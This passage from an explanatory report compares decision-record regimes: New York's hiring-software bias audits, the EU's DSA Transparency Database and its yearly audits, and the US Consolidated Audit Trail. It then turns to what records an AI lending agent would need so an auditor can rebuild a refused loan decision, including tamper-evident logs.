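| New York's bias audit | Employer, often with the vendor's data | Employer |
| Rejecting the applicant | Disputed in *Mobley* | Employer, and possibly the vendor |

An employer that tells its hiring software to reject anyone with more than ten years' experience has chosen a rule that will exclude many older people, and it would be hard to blame the vendor for applying it. Responsibility is much less clear if a model learns from past hiring that recent graduates usually get the job, because nobody wrote a rule favoring them. The vendor can say that the employer made the final decision, and the employer can say that it did not know how the model produced its scores.

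New York City makes employers, rather than software vendors, responsible for the audit because it can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere. However, *Null Compliance* points out that employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data.

Newer state laws also focus on employers. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited them from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to tell people about the AI tools used in these decisions but does not require a bias audit. Under that law, using such a tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, though a court may consider whether the employer tested it for bias. An employer may need the vendor's help to produce evidence of testing. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to sign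 contracts that require vendors to cooperate with audits and disclose any changes to the software.

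## The European Union's public database of content moderation decisions

New York City's inspectors have no list of the employers that should have posted a bias audit, and they cannot look up the hiring decisions. The European Union requires much more disclosure from online platforms such as social networks, app stores and marketplaces. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that removes a post, hides a listing or suspends an account must send the user a "statement of reasons" and submit a copy, without personal data, to a database that anyone can search and download.

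The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* is the largest public log of automated business decisions. The largest platforms began filing statements in September 2023, and smaller ones followed in February 2024. The database's counter shows 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, or about 21 million a day, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 132,000 full-time reviewers.

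### One statement, field by field

Each statement has up to 35 fields, some of which apply only to certain kinds of restriction. The table shows the main fields, filled in for an invented case in which a marketplace removes a toy from sale.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Platform and its reference number | A marketplace, no. 48213 |
| Type of content, and when it appeared | Product, 3 November 2026 |
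| What prompted the decision | The platform's own checks |
| Did software find the content? | Yes |
| Did software make the decision? | Fully automated |
| Facts relied on | "Our systems detected a violation" |
| Ground | Breach of terms and conditions |
| Rule, and why the content breaks it | "Product safety policy. This item violates our policy" |
| Category | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products |
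| Is the content also illegal? | Left blank |
| Restriction, place and dates | Removal, whole EU, from 4 November 2026 |

A reader can tell that software removed the toy within a day for a reason related to safety, but not what the toy was or what was wrong with it. No field gives the software version, the name of any reviewer or how long they spent on the case.

A complete log contains every decision, with every required field filled in, but it is informative only if an outsider can learn from it why the company acted and what to check to find out whether the company was right.

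Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes ten questions that a decision record should answer and applies them to the database. The database's format has room for full answers to four, including who decided and under which rule, and partial answers to two. It has no place for answers to the other four: why the matter was open to doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could work out the decision again, and how to challenge it. The user's own copy must explain how to challenge the decision, but the public copy leaves this out.

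Companies do not always make good use of the fields they have. Brandes drew one real statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model grade them and checked the grades. Of the 25 statements, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. In one of the better statements, the platform explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it did not use. One of the worst had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for facts, which an automatic check for blank fields would accept. In another, the platform admitted that the team making the decision did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that it could upload the statement. The sample is small, but counting filled fields could not reveal these faults.

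The categories can be just as vague. A company picks one of 17, three of which are catch-alls, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). Fields for more detail are optional. The law requires reasons that are as precise "as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark, so each company decides how precise to be. The most common category in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

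### Two sets of figures for the same decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to publish transparency reports, which give totals for their moderation decisions. If both sources are accurate, the totals should roughly match the number of statements in the database.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. They partly blamed the database's structure, which did not fit everything that platforms had to report.

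In July 2025 the Commission introduced a standard machine-readable format for the reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) uses this format to repeat the comparison for the second half of 2025, with 630 million statements from the same eight platforms. Most of these statements concern content that a platform restricted on its own initiative for breaking its terms.

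| Platform | Statements in the database (millions) | Decisions in the company's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

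The reports describe about 794 million decisions of this kind, and the database contains about 625 million. The comparison cannot show which source is wrong, or whether a company counts differently in each. The researchers suspect that companies prepare the two through partly separate processes. The cause is clearer for X, which has only ever filed statements about illegal content, although the law also covers breaches of a platform's terms. As a result, nearly 21 million decisions that X reported have no record in the database.

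For content that users had reported as illegal, the database sometimes contains more decisions than a platform's transparency report. Snapchat filed 1.76 million statements about such content, while its transparency report lists 2,961 decisions.

The figures on automation conflict too. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but marked none of their 237 million statements in the database as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated in the database, while its report describes very high levels of full automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, yet recorded practically all of them as made on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The 43% on the Commission's counter depends on what each company chose to call automated. If Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest had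 described their decisions as they do in their own reports, the figure would probably be higher.

Companies also label content differently. X applied the label for synthetic media, meaning content made or altered by AI, to almost all of its 218,000 statements, while TikTok never used it. Pinterest put everything under "other" and then usually wrote "Pin", which can be a picture or a video. A count of restricted videos across the eight platforms would therefore be wrong.

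Some statements arrive too late to be very useful. The law requires platforms to file them "without undue delay", but the median delay was about 31 days at X and 18 at TikTok. X filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period. A regulator who wanted to monitor how X handled illegal posts during an election that summer would have had to wait until the election was over.

These findings cover only part of the database, since the eight platforms' statements would be about a sixth of the total at current volumes. Two of the three most common categories concern unsafe products and consumer information, so many of the remaining statements probably come from marketplaces and other shopping services, which researchers have studied less.

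### What the statements leave out

Even a prompt and consistent statement does not show whether the decision was right, because it does not include the content. If a platform removes a photograph for nudity, the statement may look the same whether the photograph was pornography or part of a leaflet on breast cancer. An auditor using the EU's database alone therefore cannot check a random sample of decisions the way a health insurer's auditor can check a sample of denials by reading the patients' files.

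The database omits the removed posts for good reason. They often contain personal data, and publishing them would spread the material that the platform had taken down. But without the posts, outsiders must rely on the companies' own figures for how often their software is right.

Those figures can be hard to interpret. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate, but that its recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches, was 0.15%. These figures could both be true if only about 1% of the items broke the rules, because software that flagged nothing would then be 99% accurate. The recall figure could also be a mistake. Nobody can tell from the database, because it does not contain the items that the software left alone.

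According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), the database also has no way to update a decision or record the result of an appeal. If a user appeals and the platform restores the post, the public record still shows the original restriction. Researchers therefore cannot use successful appeals even as a rough guide to errors.

A more basic problem is that platforms report their own decisions, and the database contains only what they choose to send. In a test with invented records, Brandes rewrote one so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and the false version passed every automatic check. Catching such a change requires comparing the record with another that the decision-maker did not write, which the database does not provide.

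By law, the database is supposed to provide transparency, allow scrutiny of moderation decisions and help monitor the spread of illegal content. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Big data, small answers* that it falls short of these aims. Monitoring illegal content is especially difficult because of how companies fill in the form. LinkedIn and Pinterest file content that breaks both the law and their own terms as a breach of terms. An optional field lets them add that the content was also illegal, but of the eight platforms studied, only Snapchat used it systematically. A rise in illegal posts could therefore go unnoticed among the breaches of terms.

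### The yearly audits

An auditor with access to a platform's internal data can check things that outsiders cannot. The DSA requires each platform or search engine with at least 45 million users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditor access to its data, software, testing environments and staff.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, cannot charge a fee that depends on the result and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Zornetta examined the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024. Ernst & Young performed about half of the audits, Deloitte four and KPMG three. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm.

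Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", defined in the rules as a high but not absolute level of certainty. To pass a company, they must state that it complied, whereas the weaker standard of "limited assurance" would only require them to state that they had found no sign of a serious error. But the rules do not define a serious error in a transparency report, and companies largely set their own benchmarks. YouTube's benchmark was to file its statements within four days, and its auditor found that 14% were late. The same records might have passed with a two-week benchmark.

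Auditors choose their own samples, which must be representative, and the company may not interfere. No rule sets the sample size. Most auditors tested outcomes, for example by comparing published totals with internal data, and relied less on tests of the systems that produce those outcomes. Few compared the transparency reports with the database. In the findings Zornetta describes, no auditors measured for themselves how often automated moderation gets a decision wrong. To do that, they would have to re-examine removed posts and also check posts the software had left up.

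Adding up Zornetta's figures for the 19 services gives the following totals.

| Auditor's conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1,063 | 81% |
| Partly compliant | 93 | 7% |
| Not compliant | 39 | 3% |
| No verdict because the Commission was investigating | 53 | 4% |
| No verdict because the evidence was insufficient | 57 | 4% |

Auditors withheld a verdict nearly three times as often as they gave a negative one. Booking.com and Zalando account for 48 of the 57 cases of insufficient evidence. The count of negative conclusions is approximate, because another of Zornetta's tables lists one for Zalando that is missing from these figures. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an article in KPMG's magazine *Compact*, reports that every audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, but Zornetta's figures show none for eleven of the services.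 The article may be counting findings that Zornetta lists as partly compliant.

The duty to file statements of reasons applied to 17 of the 19 services. Ten passed, five fell short, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no verdict because of the Commission's investigation. Booking.com had failed to send some statements to either the users or the Commission. A software bug had stopped some of Apple's statements from reaching the database, and LinkedIn had been slow to connect parts of its service. Zalando filed some statements several weeks late, and its internal records contained transmission numbers that did not appear in the database. An outsider could not have discovered this mismatch, because finding it required comparing the database with Zalando's internal records.

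X was one of the ten that passed. Its transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, but none of its statements in the database disclosed any use of automation. Zornetta infers that the auditor checked whether X filed statements, but not whether they were accurate or complete. Anyone could have found the contradiction by comparing the two public sources.

LinkedIn's auditors could not determine whether its transparency report was correct because the company had no list of the steps and systems used to produce its figures. Access to a company's data is of limited use if nobody can explain how the company calculated the published totals from it.

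According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X replaced its first auditor, FTI, with BDO for the second round after FTI had been relatively critical of the company. The ten-year limit stops an auditor from staying too long, but it does not stop a company from dropping one after a year. That risk may discourage other firms from criticizing the companies they audit.

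KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of audits for 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG sells such audits, so it is not a neutral judge of how well they work.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round, FTI rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. After a critical audit, a company has one month to prepare a report on how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and proposes another way to comply. If the company still does not comply, the Commission has to act and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide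 turnover.

### What the database has made possible

Despite these faults, outsiders can learn things from the database that they could not learn from any single company's report. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. Companies applied 99% of the decisions across the whole European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any restrictions limited to particular countries. Automated decisions tended to be faster than manual ones and were less often limited to certain countries.

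This is useful evidence about who sets the rules for speech online. National laws on speech differ, but in practice most users are subject to one set of company rules, applied everywhere. The data cannot show whether those rules work equally well in Danish and Greek, because platforms do not have to record the language of the content. The companies also labelled their own decisions, so the link between automation and speed depends on those labels being accurate.

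Comparing companies can also reveal figures that need an explanation. In late 2025, Pinterest filed about two statements for every monthly user in the EU, TikTok about one, and LinkedIn about one for every 300 users. Pinterest's rate had been about 0.5 per user when the database began. Trujillo and colleagues find the increase odd, given that Pinterest says people take part in nearly all its decisions. People outside the company can see the increase only because of the database, and a regulator could now ask Pinterest what changed.

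The contradictions are a reason to keep the database. In the Cigna and Uber cases, outsiders needed leaked documents or a court order to compare what a company said with what it had done, while three researchers in Pisa made that comparison for eight platforms using free public data. Zornetta proposes that regulators automate it. If a platform reports that it removed 10,000 hateful posts and found 80% of them with software, a regulator's program could look for about 8,000 matching statements and flag a large gap. This would help most with the many smaller platforms that must file statements but never face an audit. It would not catch a company that gave the same false figure in both places, so *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) also proposes checking both sources against internal data.

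The database has had little visible effect on enforcement so far. The Commission has fined X €120 million, its first major fine under the DSA, according to Compact. It has also fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Neither fine is publicly known to have been based on statements of reasons. However, the investigation that kept Facebook's and Instagram's auditors from giving a verdict did cover the duty to file these statements.

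On 2 December 2026 the European Commission met the largest platforms and national regulators to discuss the quality of the data, the category labels and the inconsistencies between the two sources. Its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that participants committed to publishing the most accurate data possible, but mentions no penalty for those that have not done so.

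## The Consolidated Audit Trail: how US regulators search trading records

Anyone can search the EU's moderation database, but companies can fill it with entries too vague to check. US regulators took a stricter approach to shares and options, which now trade almost entirely by computer. Exchanges and brokers must report every order in a common format to one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which is a decision log rather than an audit. Only regulators can search it.

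### Five months to explain one afternoon

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered in less than an hour, in what became known as the "flash crash". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had to work out why. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

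The amount of data was one reason it took so long. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that for the preliminary findings alone, the SEC analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares and quotes for over 7,800 securities, exchange by exchange and millisecond by millisecond. The data also came in many formats. In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC (2010) described the collection process as "neither standardized nor fully automated".

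The final report traced the crash to a trader who was selling 75,000 futures contracts through an algorithm, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Each minute the algorithm sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If panic pushed that volume from 10,000 contracts to 50,000, its sales rose from 900 to 4,500. The algorithm finished selling within 20 minutes.

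Regulators already had several partial records of share trading. Brokers had long answered questionnaires called "blue sheets", after the colour of the paper, which were replaced by an electronic version in the late 1980s. The electronic version covers only completed trades, not orders that traders changed or cancelled. Other systems recorded orders for some shares and options. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these sources was slow and prone to error, partly because some had no common field that staff could use to match records.

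Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database. In 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which made the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, responsible for building it. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, but they did not report the system fully in place until July 2024, 14 years after the crash. A FINRA subsidiary runs it.

### Following one order

The table shows a simplified, invented order on its way from a customer to an exchange.

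| Time | Event | Who reports it | Identifiers in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | A customer orders 1,000 shares | Broker | Broker's order A17 |
| 10:00:00.020 | The broker routes the order to an exchange | Broker | A17, route R5 |
| 10:00:00.021 | The exchange receives it | Exchange | R5, exchange's order X92 |
| 10:00:03.400 | The customer cuts it to 800 shares | Broker and exchange | A17, X92 |
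| 10:00:03.900 | The exchange executes it | Exchange | X92, trade T3 |

The broker calls the order A17 and the exchange calls it X92, but both report the route as R5. The database uses this shared code to connect their records and gives the whole chain one identifier, the CAT-Order-ID. A regulator can then retrieve the order's full history across both firms with one query. The same method works when an order passes through several brokers, or when a broker splits it or combines it with others.

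Having both firms report the same route also helps expose mistakes. If the exchange reported R6 by mistake, the broker's record would have no match at the exchange, and the exchange's record would have no match at the broker. Under the 2016 plan, firms had to report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and correct errors by 8 a.m. on the third trading day after the event. The plan initially allowed up to 5% of records to be inaccurate. The database received 154 trillion records in 2024, so even an error rate of 0.01% would have meant about 15 billion wrong records.

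To put events at different firms in order, regulators need those firms' clocks to agree. A rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by up to a second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the synchronisation logs for at least three years.

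Two clocks that each meet the 50-millisecond limit can still differ by 100 milliseconds if one is fast and the other slow. In the example, the exchange's record could show the order arriving before the broker had sent it, though a regulator could still get the true sequence from the route number. But no route number connects two unrelated orders that reach different brokers 30 milliseconds apart, so a regulator who suspected that one trading program was reacting to another might be unable to prove which acted first.

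### What regulators look for

The database also gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trading across several brokers without knowing who that person is. They have to ask a broker for the name.

This helps them investigate spoofing, in which a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Someone might place large orders to buy a share through one broker, sell the same share through another as the price rises, and then cancel the buy orders. The blue sheets would show only an ordinary sale. With the audit trail, regulators can see the cancelled orders and connect them to the seller.

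In December 2022, the SEC charged an asset manager's employee and an outside trader with front-running, or trading ahead of someone else's large orders. The agency said its staff had used the audit trail to uncover the outside trader's dealings.

These searches do not require anyone to review orders one by one. The evidence of spoofing and front-running is largely in the pattern and timing of the orders. Such searches would be much less useful to a health insurer's regulator, who needs a patient's file to tell whether a denial was wrong.

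### Orders without reasons

The records show what an algorithm ordered and when, but not why. An analyst with a complete record of the seller's orders in 2010 could probably have worked out the 9% rule. The same record could not have shown whether the trader had deliberately left out a price limit, or whether anyone had tested the algorithm in a falling market. SEC and CFTC staff had to interview market participants as well as search the data, the SEC's chair said in ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010).

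Today's audit trail would not contain those orders, because it covers shares and options but not futures. Regulators could use it to study how the crash spread through the stock market, but they would need other records to find the sale they blamed for starting it.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in August 2012, when its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where an old function started running again. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. It paid a $12 million penalty.

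Examiners could have used an order log to see which firm was flooding the market and when it began, but not to find the missing code or procedure. For those, they need the firm's own records of which software version ran on each machine, who tested and approved it, what limits should have stopped the orders, and whether anyone responded to the alerts.

### Why it costs so much

In 2016, the SEC expected the system to take in 58 billion records a day and cost about $55.8 million a year. By 2024, it received about 611 billion records per trading day. Much of the growth in market data came from options, where the median number of daily quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

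The exchanges and FINRA first approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million. That was on top of more than $500 million already spent building the system, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, or roughly $1 per million records at 2024 volumes. Exchanges and brokers also pay to prepare their own reports.

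The SEC and a federal appeals court changed much of the system in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The SEC let the exchanges stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals |
| July 2025 | The court struck down the 2023 scheme for sharing the costs |
| September 2025 | The SEC relaxed the rules on linking records, late reports, searches and storage |
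| January 2026 | The SEC made the removal of personal data permanent and let the exchanges delete what they already held |
| March 2026 | The SEC approved a new funding scheme and further savings |
| November 2026 | The SEC proposed to take over the database and have Congress fund it |

Some of the savings make investigations harder. The exchanges may now delete data more than three years old, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). An investigator who discovers a scheme in its fifth year may find only the last three years in the database. The system also now creates provisional order identifiers only when a regulator asks, instead of every day, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC OKs Cheaper Overhaul for Stock Trade Tracking System* (2026). That seems sensible if regulators seldom need them, but it could slow the first days of an investigation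 after another crash.

### Who should pay

The 2023 scheme split the costs among buyers, sellers and exchanges, according to KRRO. Exchanges could pass their share on to brokers, who might then have to pay for everything. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, and the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that the SEC should have justified this. The Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, found the scheme "arbitrary and capricious". But the court left the database running, according to the law firm Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

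The exchanges then funded the system from reserves they had collected under the old scheme. The replacement scheme, which the SEC approved in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), charges fees based on the number of shares traded. It also bars exchanges from creating a new fee to pass their portion of the costs directly to brokers. The association and Citadel Securities challenged this scheme too, eight days after the SEC approved it.

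Many in the industry want Congress to fund the audit trail through the SEC's budget. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* argues that this would bring congressional oversight at no extra cost to taxpayers, because exchanges already cover the SEC's budget with fees that reach investors through their brokers. Investors would therefore probably pay either way, but Congress could refuse to fund a budget that had grown too large.

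### Privacy and legal authority

Critics object on privacy grounds that the government tracks millions of investors whom it doesn't suspect of anything. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce defended people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing" (quoted in FindKnowDo, *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*). The American Securities Association called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The association cited a leak of SEC case files as evidence that personal data was still at risk (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*).

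Removing names and addresses addresses much of the concern about theft, but less of the concern about surveillance, because the customer codes remain. The association wants to remove those too. It argues that brokers' own account numbers are enough and that brokers can quickly answer specific questions, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support*. Asking brokers might work when the SEC has already identified a suspect. But without a shared code, a spoofer who used three brokers would look like three different customers, and regulators might never think to ask the brokers about them.

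Opponents also dispute whether the SEC had the power to create the database. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) says Congress never authorised it, and the American Securities Association argues that it violates the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The SEC relies on its general powers to require records from exchanges and brokers. CEI's *Victory for liberty*, a critic's account, acknowledges that the appeals court avoided these questions in 2025. A separate class action in Texas challenges the SEC's authority.

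The proposal of 20 November 2026 would repeal Rule 613. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or an organisation it chose. Annual funding from Congress would weaken the complaint that the SEC is paying for the database without lawmakers' approval, but it would not settle whether the searches are constitutional. The SEC would also need enough people to run the system, and its chair, Paul Atkins, has said it will evaluate whether it has the resources (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and Rule 613 still applies.

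### What other industries lack

Other regulators could copy the format and identifiers fairly easily, but few oversee an industry as well suited to such a database. Share orders involve only a few kinds of event, and a price or quantity means the same thing at every firm. By contrast, deciding whether a post is hateful or a treatment is medically necessary takes judgement, so companies could record the same case differently.

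Brokers and exchanges must also register, so the SEC knows who has to report and can punish firms that fail to. New York City has no list of the employers that use hiring software. The SEC could also order an existing group of exchanges to build and pay for the database, with a fee on every trade to cover the cost. Nobody collects a similar fee on job applications or insurance claims.

Trading also has the advantage that two firms usually record the same event. If a broker falsely reports sending an order to an exchange, the exchange will have no matching record. But when a lender refuses an applicant, only the lender records how it decided, so a regulator has nothing to compare with a false entry. Some trading firms want the SEC to drop duplicate reports of orders sent to exchanges, which would save money but remove part of this check.

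Consumer lending may come closest to meeting these conditions. Regulators know who many of the lenders are, and most applications have one of a few outcomes. With a shared database, regulators could compare refusals and find a rule that excluded the same group at several lenders. But each record would need details such as the applicant's income and debts, and privacy objections have already led the SEC to remove even names and addresses from its trading database.

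## AI agents in companies: what a record must contain to rebuild a decision

An AI agent's decision on a loan application is much harder to record than a share order. The agent may take dozens of steps, choose their sequence as it goes, and search documents that change from week to week. An auditor who wants to know why it refused someone has to rebuild those steps from whatever the lender kept.

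### One refused loan

Suppose a bakery asks a lender for €40,000 to buy an oven. The lender's AI agent reads the application, collects the bakery's bank statements and tax return, asks a credit agency for a score, looks up the lending policy and calculates whether the bakery can afford the repayments. After 38 steps, it recommends refusing the loan. An underwriter confirms this, and the lender tells the bakery by letter that its cash flow is too low.

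The bakery has €23,000 a year available for repayments. It already pays €10,000 a year on an earlier loan and would pay another €10,000 on the new one, so its cash flow would cover the total 1.15 times. The agent compared this with the minimum of 1.25 in version 7 of the lending policy, because its search tool had returned an old copy. The bakery was refused the loan even though it met the current minimum, which version 8 had lowered to 1.10 two weeks earlier.

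To discover this, an auditor would need a record along these lines.

| Part of the record | Entry in the bakery's case | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Application form, 12 months of bank statements | Whether the agent had the right figures |
| Documents retrieved | Tax return; lending policy, version 7 | Whether they were complete and current |
| Versions in force | Model, instructions, search index; lending policy, version 8 | Whether the agent applied that day's rules |
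| Tool calls and results | Credit agency query failed, then returned a score; calculator returned 1.15 | Whether the agent used the results correctly |
| Options rejected | Ask for more documents; refer to a specialist | Whether the agent overlooked a better option |
| Approvals | Underwriter confirmed after nine seconds, without opening the policy | Whether a person really reviewed the case |
| Outcome | Refusal letter sent at 14:05 | Whether the lender carried out the decision |

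The rejected options do not include a smaller loan. Lending €32,000 would have cut the new repayments to €8,000 and raised the cover to 1.28, enough even under version 7.

If the lender had kept only the prompt and the final answer, the auditor would see an application and a plausible refusal. They could not tell which policy the agent had read, whether it had considered a smaller loan, or whether the underwriter had checked anything. Running the agent again would not answer these questions, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt and the search tool may now return version 8 of the policy. The second run might even approve the loan, and the auditor still would not know why the first run refused it.

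In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much an AI checker misses when it is given only the request and the final reply, by inserting errors into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of error that left the reply unchanged, the checker flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the error-free runs just as often because the text it was given was the same. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these errors and none of 100 error-free runs. Checking only the reply would fail in the same way in any setting, but checking each step is unlikely to give a perfect score on loan files, which are messier than a scripted support desk.

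The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would also record changes to an agent's tools, safety rules and search index. The bakery's problem began in the search index, so an auditor who knew when the lender had last updated the index could find every other application that the agent had judged by version 7.

### Testing a fuller record

*Brain API* (Chernov, September 2026) compared a detailed decision record with an ordinary log. Chernov's own prototype, also called Brain API, chooses between possible actions under a company's rules. It stores the options for each decision, the rule that excluded each rejected option, and the reason for the final choice. The ordinary log came from software that accepts or rejects one proposed change at a time.

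Chernov asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone.

| Question | Full record | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system accept the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor work out the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

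The score of six to two comes from ten decisions about which software settings a company's servers should accept. Chernov wrote both the prototype and the questions, and three of the questions concern a choice between options, which a log of single proposals cannot contain. The test's design therefore nearly guaranteed the result. It is a good argument for storing rejected options, but it doesn't show how often auditors would reach the right conclusion about a loan.

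The six questions are also an easier test than the bakery's case. The prototype answered all six even though it stored nothing about conditions at the time of the decision and mentioned policy versions only in the text of its rejections. A record could pass this test even if the agent had relied on an outdated policy.

Brandes constructed a good record of a bad decision, in which a system misapplied a rule about dates. Because the record contained both the rule and the dates, a reader could apply the rule again and find the mistake, but an automatic check of the record's format could not find it. That kind of check also accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were empty, so an auditor has to read some of the entries.

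### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, providers must build "high-risk" systems so that they can log events automatically for as long as they exist. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A lender might log every step its agent took and still not record which version of its policy the agent applied.

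Article 14 requires that the people responsible for human oversight be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The bakery's underwriter confirmed the refusal in nine seconds, and the log entry for that click is no evidence of understanding. Zhao suggests recording approvals in a system that the agent does not control and tying each one to the exact action it covers. The bakery's approval would be tied to the amount, the refusal and the reason for it. One approval could cover a defined batch of actions, which is more practical than asking someone to approve every step.

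Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records financial services law already requires. Six months is short for a credit dispute, and much less than the four years in Earnest's settlement. National authorities can obtain logs from a provider with a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with those authorities.

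These duties do not apply yet because EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026. According to the National Law Review, the start date for uses such as credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, take effect on 2 August 2028.

Even then, the bakery may not benefit. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, including sole traders but not limited companies. If the bakery is a limited company, the lender's agent probably falls outside the list unless it also assesses the owner, for example as the loan's guarantor.

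Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the law presumes a system compliant if it follows the official European standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Zhao reports that in September an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Lenders building agents now have about a year to prepare, but there is no finished official standard for what to log.

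### Logs that reveal later changes

Suppose someone at the lender discovers the mistake before the auditor arrives and edits the log, changing "version 7" to "version 8" and correcting the minimum. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

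A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. Software calculates a hash for each entry, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each entry also stores the hash of the one before it. If eᵢ is the content of entry i, its hash is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

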